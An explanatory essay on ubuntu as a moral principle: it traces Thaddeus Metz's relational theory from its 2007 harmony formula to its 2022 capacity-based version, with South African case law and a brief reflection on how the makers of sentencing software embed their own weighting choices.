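# Ubuntu as a moral principle for AI decisions

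## What is ubuntu, and why state it as a single principle?

Ubuntu is a southern African ethic which holds that a human being becomes a full person through relations with other people. The word literally means "humanness" in the Nguni languages, which include Zulu and Xhosa. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz has restated the ethic as a single principle of right action, and other writers have proposed ubuntu as a basis for designing and governing artificial intelligence. Its usefulness for either purpose depends on how well it can resolve disagreements about what to do.

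### The word and the maxim

Neighbouring languages have cognate words: *botho* in Sotho-Tswana, *hunhu* in Shona, *utu* in Swahili. People usually explain the ethic with a proverb, *umuntu ngumuntu ngabantu* in Nguni and *motho ke motho ka batho babang* in Sotho-Tswana, which translates as "a person is a person through other persons". To English speakers this sounds like a tautology followed by a truism, since nobody survives infancy alone.

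In the revised version of his essay "Toward an African Moral Theory" (a chapter in Ukpokolo 2017, *Themes, Issues and Problems in African Philosophy*), Metz finds two kinds of claim in the ubuntu maxim. The descriptive claim is that someone's identity as a human being depends on a community. This dependence may be causal (other people raise us and teach us to speak) or metaphysical (there is no self apart from its relationships). The prescriptive claim is that one ought to support other people morally, to be what Yiddish speakers call a mensch.

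The prescriptive reading makes sense only if personhood comes in degrees. Metz (2011) explains that in much southern African thought, one can be more or less of a person, and it is better to be more of one. Someone who says of a cruel or indifferent neighbour that "he is not a person" is criticising him morally, not denying that he is human. Personhood in this sense is close to what other traditions call virtue.

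Desmond Tutu, the Anglican archbishop and Nobel laureate, gave the best-known explanation of ubuntu in his book *No Future Without Forgiveness* (1999). Tutu wrote that saying someone has ubuntu is high praise: the person is generous, hospitable, friendly, caring and compassionate, and shares what they have. It also means "My humanity is caught up, is inextricably bound up in yours." Tutu moves from a list of virtues to a claim about what human beings are, which is supposed to give us a reason to have the virtues. The claim is not enough on its own, because people's identities also depend on rivals and on those who injured them, and that dependence does not show what anyone owes to whom.

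Explaining ubuntu by the proverb seems to be a recent practice, at least in print. Gade (2013) traced written uses of "ubuntu" from 1846 to 2012 and found that texts from before 1950 apparently always define it as a human quality. Authors began to call it a philosophy, an ethic, a worldview or a form of African humanism only in the second half of the twentieth century, and they first used the proverb to explain it in the 1990s. Speakers may have connected the two long before any writer did. Still, there is no founding text from which philosophers could take the doctrine. Metz accepts this and concludes that they are free to interpret ubuntu. Because precolonial peoples understood it in various ways, he argues, anyone who uses the idea now has to choose an interpretation and defend the choice.

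### Ubuntu in the courts and the Truth Commission

Gade found that writers took a particular interest in ubuntu while Zimbabwe and then South Africa were moving from white minority rule to black majority rule. South Africa's interim constitution of 1993 did not define ubuntu, but its closing passage on national reconciliation referred to "a need for ubuntu but not for victimisation".

Two years later the new Constitutional Court had to decide whether the state could still execute murderers. The case, *S v Makwanyane* (1995), concerned two men sentenced to death for their part in an armed robbery in which the robbers shot dead two policemen and two security officials. The judges unanimously struck down the death penalty for murder. According to the court's synopsis, the leading judgment, by Arthur Chaskalson, rested on the rights to life and dignity, the arbitrariness and possible error of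 death sentences, and the lack of proof that execution prevents murder better than life imprisonment does. Ubuntu was not the main ground for the decision.

Several of Chaskalson's colleagues invoked ubuntu in separate opinions and described it differently. Justice Langa wrote that its dominant theme was that another person's life is at least as valuable as one's own. Justice Madala associated it with humaneness, social justice and fairness, and argued that the death penalty violates it because executing someone means giving up on rehabilitation. Justice Mahomed wrote of an instinctive capacity to love other people. Justice Mokgoro listed group solidarity, compassion, respect, dignity, conformity to basic norms and collective unity.

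The Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which Tutu chaired, took up the same language when it investigated the political crimes of the apartheid years. In its final report, it tied ubuntu to restorative justice, which treats crime as an injury to people more than as an offence against the state and seeks to repair the damage to victims, offenders and their community. The commissioners quoted Mokgoro and Langa, as well as Susan van der Merwe, whose husband disappeared in 1978, allegedly killed by a guerrilla unit. She told a hearing in 1996 that she had learned the Tswana form of the proverb from him, and she asked the commission to help people throw their weapons away.

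In *Ubuntu Does Not Require Forgiveness*, Mbebe argues that the commission misrepresented ubuntu by conflating it with amnesty and emotional closure, and so put undue pressure on victims to forgive for the sake of national unity. People who all claim ubuntu as their own therefore disagree about whether a victim of apartheid violence owed the perpetrator forgiveness.

### The complaint that ubuntu is too vague

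The drafters of the final constitution of 1996 dropped the word "ubuntu", but judges kept using it in cases ranging from contract and civil wrongs to political and economic rights. In *The Uses of Ubuntu under the South African Constitution* (2026), Ramalekana calls much of this use "haphazard and under-theorised". She says the courts have mostly treated ubuntu as another name for values already in the constitution, especially dignity. She wants judges to use ubuntu more and to develop it on its own terms.

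In *Ubuntu depends on what you had for breakfast* (2009), the columnist Eusebius McKaiser called ubuntu "a terribly opaque notion", unfit to guide action or to ground a legal decision. He recalled a law lecturer who defined "public morality" as whatever "depends on what a judge had for breakfast", and wondered whether the lecturer also had ubuntu in mind. In support of his criticism, he reported that Metz had counted at least eight definitions of ubuntu in *Makwanyane*, each of which would produce odd results if judges applied it consistently in other areas of law.

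McKaiser argued that if ubuntu requires us to respect another's life at least as much as our own, then it forbids killing in self-defence and killing someone who is committing genocide and will not stop. He also argued that a judge who says ubuntu requires rehabilitation is only using a grander word for rehabilitation.

The self-defence example shows a slightly different problem with Langa's definition from the one McKaiser wanted to show. The problem is more that the definition needs an outside rule to give an answer than that it gives the wrong one. Langa puts the other person's life no lower than mine, which does not forbid me to kill an attacker but does not settle which of us may survive. Settling that requires a rule about aggressors. Mahomed gave one in the same case, holding that killing in self-defence is justifiable because the victim has a clear right to stay alive, but he did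 not derive it from ubuntu.

Defenders have sometimes seemed to concede the point. In *Ubuntu and the Law in South Africa*, Mokgoro (1998) wrote that ubuntu seems to be "one of those things that you recognise when you see it". Critics often cite her as saying that one can only "know it when I see it", but that wording is Metz's paraphrase. She declined to define ubuntu because she thought an abstract definition in a foreign language would go against the African worldview that the word expresses. She did list its key values, but she added that its social value will always depend on the approach and purpose of whoever relies on it, which is very nearly what McKaiser was complaining about.

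In *Makwanyane*, Justice Ackermann also explained why such latitude is a problem. He objected that the guidelines for imposing the death sentence left so much to individual evaluation that two courts, given the same accused and the same facts, would sometimes reach different conclusions. He accepted that no system of punishment avoids this entirely, but thought it intolerable where a life was at stake. He was not discussing ubuntu, but the same concern applies to any broad standard a court proposes to use.

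### What a moral theory would add

Metz responded by looking for a moral theory, meaning a principle that states, with as few properties as possible, what all right acts have in common and wrong acts lack. Such a theory has to explain why acts as different as lying, kidnapping and breaking promises are all wrong.

Western philosophy has two standard answers to what makes an act wrong. According to utilitarianism, acts are wrong insofar as they reduce people's quality of life, and the usual form of the theory requires us to do whatever produces the most well-being overall. According to Kantianism, acts are wrong insofar as they degrade people's autonomy, their capacity to govern their own lives.

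Philosophers also speak of *pro tanto* reasons, which count for or against an act but can be outweighed by other reasons. For example, the fact that a remark would deceive someone is a pro tanto reason not to make it, but the need to hide a refugee from a killer may be a stronger reason to make it.

Metz explains in *The Motivation for “Toward an African Moral Theory”* (2007) that he looked for an African principle to set beside these two and found little in the English-language literature that was meant to be one. He illustrates the gap with a judge who must decide whether and how to punish an offender who is plainly guilty under a fair law. The maxim about persons doesn't help her. Neither does knowing that ubuntu favours community over individualism, because she could serve the community with either a suspended sentence or a harsh one. The usual list of values (generosity, compassion,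 forgiveness, respect, equality and so on) in effect gives her pro tanto reasons with no weights attached, and leaves open whether she should show compassion to the offender or to the victim, and how much, given that she must also treat people as equals.

A theory would give the judge more guidance. As Metz sketches it, a Kantian judge would ask what the offender's misdeed warrants, while a utilitarian judge would ask what will deter him and others. A judge who followed Metz's version of ubuntu would pass the sentence likely to promote relationships in which people see themselves as members of one group and act for one another's sake. Metz says this would probably be a sentence that helps to reconcile the offender with his victims.

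Another reason to want a single principle is that a principle with definite implications can be tested and found wrong. Metz considers a theory better justified the more it entails duties that hardly anyone disputes, and the better it explains them. A bare list of values can't be tested this way, because whenever it seems to give the wrong result, a defender can say that compassion should have counted for a little more and equality for a little less.

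But Metz wanted something "more unified and determinate", and those are separate qualities. "Do whatever is best" is a single principle that doesn't settle what anyone should do. A traffic code settles most of what happens at a junction, even though it is made up of many separate rules. So reducing ubuntu to one principle does not by itself answer McKaiser.

### Three grades of determinacy

Principles vary in how much they settle, and three grades are enough to describe this for most purposes. Suppose Metz's judge is choosing between prison and a supervised programme of apology and repair.

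A principle is *determinate* in a case when it and the facts together entail a verdict. "Never send a first offender to prison" is determinate here if the judge knows the offender's record.

A principle is *determinate given a rule* when it gives a verdict only after someone adds a further rule. For example, "Pass the sentence most likely to reconcile the offender with those he harmed" gives no answer if the victim would accept an apology but the victim's family would not. It does give an answer if we add the rule that the victim's response comes first.

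A principle is *orienting* when it names what matters but leaves people to judge how to weigh it. For example, a judge who follows the principle "Show compassion to everyone involved" can't ignore the victim, but two judges who both take it seriously can still pass different sentences.

Metz relies on a similar distinction when he objects that the maxim is too indeterminate to be useful "either on its own or combined with additional, mid-level judgments". The grades describe how a principle performs in a particular case, so the same principle may settle an easy case and only orient the judge in a hard one. Ignorance is a different problem from indeterminacy. Utilitarianism can be determinate and still leave us unable to decide, because nobody knows which sentence would do the most good. A principle can also be determinate but wrong, as a rule to sentence offenders by the alphabetical order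 of their surnames would be.

By this measure, *Makwanyane* is weak evidence that ubuntu decides cases. The judges who invoked ubuntu agreed on the outcome but gave ubuntu different meanings, and the leading judgment had already reached the same outcome through the rights to life and dignity.

An orienting principle may be good enough for a judge. She can question the parties, notice something about the family that no rule anticipated, and give reasons that a higher court can reject. Mokgoro defended judicial value choices on similar grounds, arguing that when judges state the values behind a decision, others can criticize those values.

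Now suppose a company builds software to recommend sentences to every court in the country. Its makers must decide beforehand what information the system uses, which outcomes training rewards, and what happens when the victim and the family want different things. If their principle is only orienting, someone still has to do the weighing. The makers do it themselves when they set a numerical weight, or they leave it to the people they pay to rate sample recommendations as good or bad. A language model that works from written principles can respond to the details of a case without a table of weights, but its makers still influence, through training, which ways of weighing it tends to use.

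Such a system might well remove the inconsistency that troubled Ackermann, by giving the same recommendation on the same facts. To do so, it would repeat one set of choices in every courtroom, including choices that nobody wrote down and that the offender cannot dispute. Makers who say their system follows ubuntu therefore need to know, for each kind of case, whether the recommendation came from the principle or from their own choices.

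## What does Metz's principle say, and how did he reach it?

Under the 2007 version of Metz's principle, an act is right to the extent that it promotes relationships in which people think of themselves as a "we" and help one another out of sympathy. Metz reached it by elimination in "Toward an African Moral Theory" (later revised for Ukpokolo's collection), where he lists twelve moral judgements, tests six principles against them, and keeps the one that seems able to account for all twelve.

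### Twelve judgements as data

Metz uses the method that the American political philosopher John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. This means starting from particular moral judgements that people hold more firmly than any theory (philosophers call these intuitions), looking for a principle that would entail them, and then adjusting the principle or the judgements until they fit. Metz thinks a principle can entail every intuition and still fail because it explains them badly, and he rejects the most popular rival to his own principle for this reason.

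He takes Africans and Westerners to agree, more or less equally, that it is pro tanto wrong:

- to kill innocent people for money
- to have sex with someone who does not consent
- to deceive people, except in defence of oneself or others
- to steal things one does not need
- to break a promise, or otherwise betray trust, for a small personal gain
- to discriminate by race when giving out opportunities

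He thinks more people in sub-Saharan Africa than in the West would add that it is pro tanto wrong:

- to make policy while people still dissent, instead of seeking consensus
- to make retribution a central aim of criminal justice, instead of reconciliation
- to create wealth mainly through competition, instead of cooperation
- to distribute wealth mainly according to individual rights, instead of need
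- to ignore other people and flout communal norms, instead of joining in traditions and rituals
- to stay unmarried and childless, instead of creating a family

Metz explains the less familiar ones with examples. He illustrates need with a saying about cows: if the milk of your first cow is enough for you, under ubuntu you should give away the milk of the second. He illustrates ignoring others with a study of a convent where, after chores and prayers, the German nuns often knitted or sewed while the African nuns sat and talked. The Germans thought the Africans were lazy, and the Africans thought the Germans cared more about practical matters than about people.

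All twelve are only pro tanto, meaning that other considerations can outweigh them. For example, Metz says many Africans would judge that Nelson Mandela was right, all things considered, to put politics before his family.

Metz bases his claim that the last six judgements are more common in Africa on several dozen works of anthropology and philosophy, on conferences, on his students in Johannesburg, and on talks with fellow members of an advisory panel on ubuntu, not on a survey. He calls these six judgements tendencies and says that plenty of African societies and individuals depart from them. This evidence is enough to support his modest conclusion that people who hold these judgements have good reason to accept the principle that best unifies them. That conclusion doesn't imply that the principle is true. In *Ubuntu as a Moral Theory*, a set of replies to four critics that he published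 the same year, Metz wrote that he did not yet believe the principle himself, though he thought it a serious competitor to the Western theories. Metz (2022), in *A Relational Moral Theory*, recalls that he soon came to believe it.

Metz also requires the principle to have a secular foundation. It may cover how people should treat God or the ancestors, if they exist, but it may not be based on them.

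### Five principles that fail

Metz begins with respect for human dignity, a principle he labels U1 and finds in Mokgoro's opinion in *Makwanyane*. If dignity lies in autonomy, the principle is Kant's, and it does not easily explain why anyone should keep up rituals, have children or prefer reconciliation to retribution. If dignity lies in human life itself, the principle sounds more African but does not explain why lying and promise-breaking are wrong, since they need not damage anyone's life. Metz grants that lies and quarrels may endanger lives in a small society whose members must hunt, farm and fight off neighbours together, because they weaken the community that keeps everybody alive. But a modern society survives a good deal of lying, and many Africans would still think honesty morally right there.

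His next candidate is the promotion of other people's well-being (U2), a reading he associates with the Ghanaian philosophers Kwasi Wiredu and Kwame Gyekye. Like other theories that count only welfare, it has the problem of permitting theft or racial discrimination when the act serves the greater good and the victims never find out.

Gyekye adds individual rights to the pursuit of well-being (U3), which deals with the case of secret theft. Metz answers that consensus, cooperation and tradition can be inefficient ways of raising welfare, since much social science favours majority voting, markets and unconventional behaviour. This is the weakest of the five eliminations because it depends on a sweeping empirical claim for which he cites nothing. Gyekye could also reply that people who lose every vote, or share no customs with their neighbours, are worse off for it.

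Metz thinks the dominant principle in the literature is probably self-realization (U4), on which an act is right insofar as it develops one's own nature as a social being. On this reading, the proverb about persons is an instruction to become more of a person. Metz's counterexample is a patient who will die without a new kidney when nobody will give one. The patient can go on relating well to others for years only by killing someone for the organ, so the principle seems to permit the murder. Adding rights would block that result, but then the principle could never allow anyone to die for others, even for their own children, because death ends self-realization. A defender has to say that such a sacrifice expresses a person's communal nature more fully than all the years of life they give up would.

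Metz grants this for the sake of argument, but he objects that even if self-realization entails all twelve judgements, it explains them badly. He says the basic reason for me to help you is that it would be good for you, whereas the theory implies that the basic reason is that it would make me a better person.

Jason van Niekerk, a philosopher then writing a thesis on ubuntu, defended self-realization against both objections. He argued that murdering someone for an organ would damage the killer's character so badly that no further moral growth could follow. Metz replied that the killer could immediately take a pill and forget the murder. Van Niekerk also compared a life to a song or a story, which a single dreadful passage can ruin. Metz thought a four-part piece of chamber music could still be worth hearing if only the second part were bad. On the objection about explanation, van Niekerk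 pointed out that on his view a good person does act for the sake of others. Metz gave a strong reply, that such a person would have to believe others are worth helping for their own sake, which the theory implies is false.

But none of the twelve judgements supports the complaint about explanation. Futter (2016) argues in *Ethical Methodology in Metz's Theory of Ubuntu* that if African ethics connects virtue with self-realization, then Metz has found a fault in the tradition, not a reason to interpret it differently. This seems right. The complaint may be good philosophy, but it supports Metz's principle more as a moral theory than as a reading of ubuntu.

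The fifth candidate is solidarity with groups whose survival is in danger (U5). Metz takes it from a management book by Lovemore Mbigi and Jenny Maree, who connect ubuntu with strikes and rent boycotts by the poor. He easily rejects it, because keeping a promise or raising a family can be right even when it does nothing to reduce poverty.

The remaining principle is harmony (U6). Tutu called social harmony the greatest good and wrote that people should avoid whatever undermines it, including anger, the lust for revenge and success through aggressive competition. Metz liked this principle partly because it places value in relationships. The first four place it in the individual, which is odd for an ethic usually described as communitarian. But "produce harmony and reduce discord" gives little guidance until someone defines harmony.

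### Identity and solidarity

Harmony might mean a shared *identity*, for which Metz gives four conditions. A person thinks of themselves as part of a group and refers to it as "we". The other members include that person in their "we" (someone can't become a Zulu just by talking about "us Zulus"). The members share goals, perhaps for the same reasons. They also coordinate to reach those goals, though not necessarily by the same means or with equal effort. Families, clubs, churches, firms and nations can all meet these conditions to different degrees, since people may share more goals, rank them higher, or sacrifice more for them. The opposite is division, in which people define themselves against one another and pursue goals that clash or that put others beneath them.

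Metz doubts that identity has much moral value on its own. His example is the party that enforced apartheid, whose members had a strong shared sense of self. Outsiders had no duty to promote this shared identity, and although members might have owed one another some loyalty, they had a much stronger duty to try to dissolve the group.

Harmony might instead mean *solidarity*, which Metz called good-will in 2007. It has six components. One person

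- wishes another well,
- believes that the other is worthy of help,
- aims to help,
- acts so as to help,
- does it for the other's sake, and
- feels good on learning that the other has benefited and bad on learning of harm.

In the model case these are causally linked, so that the aim of helping partly causes the help. Metz's examples are nursing, teaching and charity work. The opposite is ill-will, such as sadism or pleasure in someone's misfortune.

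Metz offers two more cases to show that identity and solidarity can each exist without the other. In the first, workers and managers at a firm readily say "we" and take part in joint projects (Metz imagines them saying "We're MTN", after the South African telephone company), yet the workers do not usually work for the managers' sake. In the second, two strangers are in separate rooms, each with a button that gives the other a tasty meal or some money in the bank. Each man knows what his own button does, but neither knows who is behind his own good luck, and both keep pressing. They care about each other without forming a "we" or coordinating anything.

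Metz thinks that if we had to choose between shared identity and solidarity, solidarity would "usually win". He prefers the combination to either alone, because helping each other anonymously is less desirable than caring for one another and knowing it. He calls the combination friendship, or love in a broad sense. Under his principle, an action is right just insofar as it "promotes shared identity among people grounded on good-will", and wrong to the extent that it fails to do this and tends to encourage division and ill-will.

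The apartheid party is a harder case for this formula than Metz makes it. Members of such a party can be kind to each other, which gives them solidarity as well as identity. The party is wrong under the formula only if we also count its relations with the people it oppressed, and count them heavily enough to outweigh the members' fellowship. Metz presumably would, but his definitions of identity and solidarity don't include these weights, and he says only "usually" about how to trade one against the other.

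### Three of the judgements explained

Metz says that accounting for the twelve judgements is now fairly straightforward, and for some of them it is.

A liar isn't cooperating with the person deceived or treating that person as one of "us", and lies tend to leave people worse off. This explains well why lying is unfriendly, but it describes the lie itself. The formula is about what an act promotes, and some lies promote a great deal of harmony.

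A judge who follows Metz's principle has to consider how a sentence will affect future relationships, so she can't punish an offender merely because he did wrong and in proportion to the wrong. This fits the judgement against retribution. But utilitarians also reject retribution because they look to the future effects of punishment, so rejecting it gives harmony no advantage over well-being. The preference for reconciliation does favour harmony, because reconciling people means restoring the kind of relationship that Metz's principle values.

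The duty to marry and have children is the most distinctive of the three. Metz explains it by saying that new human beings enlarge and deepen the "we". This gives people a reason to have children, which a theory of autonomy would struggle to provide, but it gives them an equally good reason to adopt children or found a choir. The judgement on Metz's list is specifically about marriage and procreation, and the formula doesn't explain why those matter more than other ways of enlarging the "we".

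The problem is not limited to lying. If five patients who need organs would go on to form a devoted community, and a surgeon could save them by secretly killing a recluse whom nobody knows, the formula as Metz states it appears to recommend the killing. Metz used a similar case against self-realization, and his own formula fails this one for the reason he gave against well-being. He recognizes the problem and says that the principle needs restrictions on the means people may use. He suggests that the neatest would be a ban on using division and ill-will to promote identity and solidarity. With "restrictions of some kind" in place, he claims, the principle is better than the other five.

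That ban would be tidier than Gyekye's addition of rights to welfare, because it uses only ideas already in the theory. Still, Metz did not test the theories evenly. He judged the rivals as stated, or with repairs that he then examined for new faults, but he chose harmony by relying on a repair he had not yet worked out. When the philosopher Allen Wood pressed the objection, Metz said he was "absolutely convinced" by it, and his later versions call for honouring communal relationships or the capacity for them instead of simply promoting them.

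### Fit and prediction

Metz chose the twelve judgements, and he chose the principle because it fits them, so their agreement can't also count as a successful prediction. A principle fitted to twelve judgements may fail on a thirteenth. Statisticians call this danger overfitting, and they guard against it by holding back some of the data until the model is finished, which Metz didn't do.

There are two reasons to doubt that Metz overfitted his principle to the twelve judgements. Overfitting mostly affects complicated models, and his has two main ingredients, both of which he can define without mentioning any of the judgements. He also didn't invent the idea of harmony to fit the list, since Tutu and others had already put it forward. A more serious worry is that "harmony" may be too loose. If it can stretch to cover whatever result one already expects, it is easy to fit twelve judgements.

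The choice of judgements matters too. Futter notices that courage is missing from Metz's list, and apparently from the scholarly literature on African ethics, although peoples such as the Zulu seem to have prized valour in war. He suspects that the selection gives a lopsided picture. A principle of friendliness will naturally do better on a list that omits such courage. The judgement that it is wrong to run away from a battle would have been a real test, because the formula condemns the deserter for abandoning his comrades, but by staying he would have taken part in perhaps the clearest case of division.

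Metz has since lengthened the list. In *Metz on the Common Good and the Relational Theory*, Woodard counts sixteen judgements in the 2022 book, including that it is typically wrong for political leaders not to do what is likely to improve people's lives. Metz says his theory explains all of them. But he had also changed the theory by then, so the additions don't show that the 2007 formula predicted anything.

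He has also applied the 2022 version to medicine, research, education and business, and new evidence would most likely come from those applications. The debate over genetic enhancement is a representative example. In *Cross-cultural and Applied Ethics in the Light of a Relational Moral Theory*, Metz (2025) argues that his principle counts against enhancement, because great inequalities of talent would distance people from one another much as great inequalities of wealth do. Luís Cordeiro-Rodrigues and Cornelius Ewuoso argue that the same principle supports at least one kind, enhancement that would make people enjoy being part of a "we" and help others out of sympathy. Metz replies, among other things, that he would find it off-putting to date someone with a nearly pure nature, and that he wants a spouse who has freely chosen him. Those may be good reasons, but they depend heavily on his views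 about freedom and credit for virtue, and little on identity and solidarity.

A new case tests a moral theory only if people already agree about the answer, and they don't agree about enhancement. The exchange does show that informed readers can start from the same principle and reach opposite verdicts, so in this case, at least, the principle guides judgment without settling the answer.

### Farland's doubts about the intuitions

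In *‘African Intuitions’ and Moral Theory*, Farland (2007) agreed with Metz that moral thinking should start from intuitions. But he doubted that Metz had picked the right sort or that a single principle could explain them.

Some of his objections concern particular items, and Metz answers them one at a time. One is that stealing "unnecessary" goods may not be so bad if the owner doesn't need them or the thief needs the money. Metz says he had in mind a thief who is already well off, such as someone who steals a car because she dislikes the colour of her own. Another is that many Africans approve of affirmative action. In response, Metz rewords the item to exclude using race to redress past discrimination. A third is that the Zulu sometimes executed murderers. Metz agrees, but replies that they may have done so to placate angry ancestors or deter others, which would not be retribution.

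These are reasonable answers, and reflective equilibrium allows a theorist to revise the data. But the more freely he revises, the less the fit between principle and data proves. For affirmative action, Metz has built an exception for redress into the judgement, though one might have hoped the principle would explain why redress makes a difference.

Farland also held that the judgements about childlessness, communal life, consensus and competition are of the wrong type. W. D. Ross, the British philosopher who first analysed pro tanto duties with care, spoke of general features that make acts right or wrong, such as beneficence. Giving money to Oxfam is only an instance of beneficence. Similarly, Farland says, staying childless is an act that African societies often disapprove of, not the feature that makes it wrong. Metz admits that his list is a "motley bunch" but thinks that instances will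 do, since a good theory should explain why these acts are wrong to some degree. That is fair, but it makes the test easier to pass. If nobody has said what is wrong with competitive business (perhaps the greed, or the harm to the losers), defenders of each theory can pick the feature that suits them.

His deepest objection is that the principle makes the intuitions redundant. If the only goal is to promote harmony, an act either serves that goal or it doesn't. When someone would promote more harmony by not having children, the principle gives no reason to call their childlessness pro tanto wrong. On this view, Metz can say that such acts are generally wrong, but not that there is always a moral reason against them.

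Metz answers by comparing his view with theories on which we should promote several goods at once. On such a theory, killing one person to save five is wrong to a degree, because a life is lost, but still justified overall. He thinks harmony can work the same way, though he says he isn't sure the reply succeeds.

It seems to succeed for some of the twelve and not others. Killing someone ends the relationships that person had, and that loss is real even when the total goes up. But a person who never has children forgoes a possible relationship without damaging an existing one, and if other relationships more than make up for it, it is hard to see what there is to regret.

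### What Metz left open

Metz ended the essay with a list of questions that he thought had to be answered before his theory could be fairly compared with the long-established Western ones. In the cases those questions cover, his principle could give a definite answer only with an additional rule, which is missing.

One question is whether an act's rightness depends on its actual results or its expected ones. A judge might arrange a meeting between an offender and his victim that everyone expects to help, but that ends in a fistfight. Whether she acted wrongly depends on the answer. Metz quotes John Mbiti, a scholar of African religion, who wrote that in African worldviews an act is not evil if it hurts no relationship and nobody discovers the breach of custom. That would make actual results decisive, and it would mean that adultery is not evil if it stays secret and hurts no relationship.

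Another question is whether the agent has to be part of the harmony. A mediator might reconcile hundreds of strangers and have no time for her own friends. Metz asks whether morality requires her to be as loving as possible or to produce as much love as possible, and the word "promotes" suggests the second.

One may also have to choose between some harmony among insiders and more harmony among outsiders. Metz says most writers on African ethics believe that charity begins at home, but "home" could mean one's lineage, family, existing relationships, or whoever lives nearby.

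Metz also asks whether harmony is possible on a global scale, or whether love is partial by nature. Tutu thought people could extend it to everyone. Under Metz's definitions, solidarity is easier to extend this far than identity. I can wish a stranger on another continent well and send money, but we share an identity only if the stranger also counts me as one of "us" and we coordinate our actions toward some common end.

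Finally, Metz asks whether one may create a little discord now for the sake of more harmony later, and whether some means of promoting harmony are objectionable even though they involve no discord. For instance, a drug in the water supply might make a whole town fond of one another without causing discord. Most people would object to it, but a principle based only on the relationships an act promotes doesn't explain why.

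## Should communal relationships be promoted or honoured?

Metz's 2007 principle was to promote communal relationships. He changed it because a person whose only aim is to maximise something will sometimes have reason to kill for it.

Metz (2011) gives his own version of the case of the surgeon and the recluse. A doctor has three patients who will each die without a new organ, and a fourth, relatively healthy patient whose organs would save all of them. Killing the fourth patient ends all her relationships and is itself an act of extreme ill-will. But it lets the three survivors continue their relationships for decades. If the patients are about equally sociable, saving three sets of relationships outweighs both the loss of one set and the ill-will of the killing. So a doctor whose duty is to promote communal relationships must kill her.

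Metz supposes that killing the patient would produce more communal relationships in the long run, so it does not answer him to say that such killings rarely stay secret and that a town where doctors harvest their patients' organs would soon have little harmony left. That is probably true of most towns, but it makes the patient's safety depend on how likely other people are to find out.

Allen Wood, whose criticism had persuaded Metz that the formula needed changing, suggested that people should act harmoniously instead of promoting harmony. Metz first tried to keep harmony as a goal but restrict how people may pursue it. In one version, they may not use substantial discord to promote harmony, except against those who have been discordant. In another, they may not degrade anyone's dignity, which people have because they are capable of harmonious relationships. He was reluctant to drop the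 goal because African thinkers often justify practices by their results. Kwasi Wiredu, for example, defends government by consensus by arguing that it keeps minorities from becoming disaffected.

### Honouring friendliness

By 2011 Metz had stopped arguing that people should promote communal relationships and argued instead that people should honour them. Promoting a value means bringing about as much of it as possible, by whatever means work best. Honouring a value means respecting it in one's own conduct, even when violating it would produce more of it overall. For example, someone who promotes honesty would tell one lie to prevent five, while someone who honours it would refuse to lie, though she might try to talk the other five people out of lying.

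For Metz, honouring communal relationships roughly means being as friendly as one can and encouraging friendliness in others, but never by "a very unfriendly means". "Friendly" is shorthand for identity and solidarity together. The doctor who kills a patient for her organs subordinates her to other people's ends and harms her for their sake. This is about as unfriendly as anyone can be, so the number of people saved makes no difference.

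This formula also answers a question that Metz left open in 2007, whether one may create a little discord now for more harmony later. It seems to allow a little. If I falsely tell each of two estranged brothers that the other has been asking after him, the lie is hardly a very unfriendly one. But Metz does not say how unfriendly an act must be to count as "very" unfriendly, so it is unclear how much discord the formula allows.

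He also carefully defines how much weight a human right carries. A right holds even if breaking it would bring "marginal gains" in value or somewhat fewer violations of the same right. He clearly means this to protect the patient from the doctor, though it is less clear whether her right would still hold if her death would save a city.

### From relationships to the capacity for them

Later in the same article, Metz begins to revise his account of what people should respect. He wants to explain human rights, which everyone holds equally, and he thinks they rest on dignity. If dignity came from actually being in community, a prisoner in solitary confinement would have lost his, whereas most of us think the confinement is an affront to a dignity he still has. If dignity depended on how much ubuntu a person had achieved, a scoundrel would have a weaker right to life than Nelson Mandela.

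Metz therefore locates dignity in the capacity for communal relationship. Some people have more of this capacity than others, but he holds that everyone above a certain threshold has equal dignity. He also holds that people who misuse the capacity keep their dignity because they could still act otherwise.

The 2011 article uses this idea mainly to account for human rights. *A Relational Moral Theory* (2022) makes it the basis of right action in general. Mofolo quotes the formula in *Africanity of Thaddeus Metz's Relational Moral Theory*: an act is right exactly when it respects individuals because they are capable of taking part in harmonious relationships. Our basic duties are now to individuals, not to relationships. Woodard explains that we must not stunt or impede anyone's capacity for such relationships, and that we have strong reason to form communal relationships with people and to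 help them do the same with others.

The three formulas lead to different verdicts on some fairly simple cases. Only the first case below is Metz's own, and the other verdicts are inferences from his wording.

| Act | Promote communal relationships (2007) | Be as friendly as one can, without very unfriendly means (2011) | Respect people's capacity for communal relationship (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
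| Kill one patient to save three | Permits | Forbids | Forbids |
| Kill a popular attacker to save a recluse | Forbids, if more relationships would survive with the attacker | Forbids, unless one adds an exception for aggressors | Permits, if nothing gentler would work |
| Secretly drug a town so that people grow fond of one another but can no longer choose their friends | Permits | Unclear, since the act is kindly meant but coercive | Forbids |
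| Spend a free evening alone when a lonely neighbour would like company | Forbids | Forbids | Probably permits |

A duty to promote communal relationships can forbid too much as well as too little. Suppose a man with a large and loving family is about to murder a woman nobody knows. Her death would end hardly any relationships and his would end dozens, so a bystander who wants to promote communal relationships ought not to shoot him to save her. Under the 2022 formula, the woman's capacity for communal relationships counts as much as the attacker's, even if she never uses it.

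The two later formulas differ on whether one may spend an evening alone instead of keeping a neighbour company. Taken literally, "as friendly as one can" requires as much friendliness as possible, so anyone who follows it will rarely have an evening to themselves. The 2022 formula gives a strong reason to keep the neighbour company but doesn't require the maximum. It is more humane but less definite, because it leaves open how many evenings one may keep for oneself.

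It is harder to find an act that only the 2011 formula permits. This formula seems to be halfway between the other two. It keeps some of the 2007 formula's concern with producing friendliness, and it already has most of the restrictions that the 2022 formula explains by appeal to dignity.

### When may one be unfriendly?

A principle that forbids all very unfriendly treatment would require pacifism, and Metz notes that almost nobody who believes in human rights is a pacifist. He therefore adds that treating a person in a substantially unfriendly way degrades her capacity for friendliness if the treatment is not meant to counteract proportionate unfriendliness on her part. Such treatment need not be degrading if it is necessary to prevent or correct her comparable unfriendliness.

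Metz's reason is that respecting someone's capacity means treating her in light of how she has used it. This gives him a rule about aggressors, which Justice Langa's account of ubuntu in *Makwanyane* lacked, and he derives it from the same value that makes killing wrong. He acknowledges that Kantians justify coercion with a parallel rule about the misuse of freedom.

The rule clearly forbids kidnapping. Someone who locks a stranger in a room for ransom treats her in an extremely unfriendly way, and she has done nothing for him to counteract. Wanting the money for his children's surgery would not justify it, because the rule depends on what the victim has done, not on how good the cause is.

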